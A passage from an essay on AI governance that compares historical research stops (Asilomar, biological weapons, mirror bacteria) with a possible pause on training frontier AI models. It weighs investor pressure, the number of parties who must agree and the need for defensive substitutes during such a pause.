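All three stops were probably easier than one on AI would be. Mirror bacteria have no customers, and for the major powers biological weapons were a poor substitute for the nuclear weapons they already had. Recombinant DNA was valuable, but that stop was short and scientists could end it by improving containment. None of the three involved giving up something very valuable indefinitely while competitors might take it.

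An unconditional stop on training at level C would require that. Companies already sell models that find software flaws, and defenders rely on them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market flotation eleven days before it announced its delay, according to UA.News. Adamala and colleagues warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had built a business on them, which supports Scher and colleagues' advice to stop early. It is probably too late to follow that advice for AI models at level C, though not for systems far more capable than any that exist.

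Three cases are too few to show that a stop is impossible when the parties would have to give up a lot. The chance of a stop also depends on how many people have to agree. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the dangerous experiments, and their leaders knew each other. Only a few companies can now train the most capable AI models, so a joint stop is at least conceivable, but these companies answer to investors and governments, which were largely absent from Asilomar.

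Whether a stop lasts may depend most on whether people have substitutes for what they give up. Nuclear powers could give up germ weapons, and chemists mirror cells, because they had other ways to get most of what they wanted. A stop at level C would be easier to keep if defenders had a comparable alternative, such as a publicly funded programme that used existing models to fix the most important software. Without one, every serious cyberattack during the stop would add to the pressure to end it.
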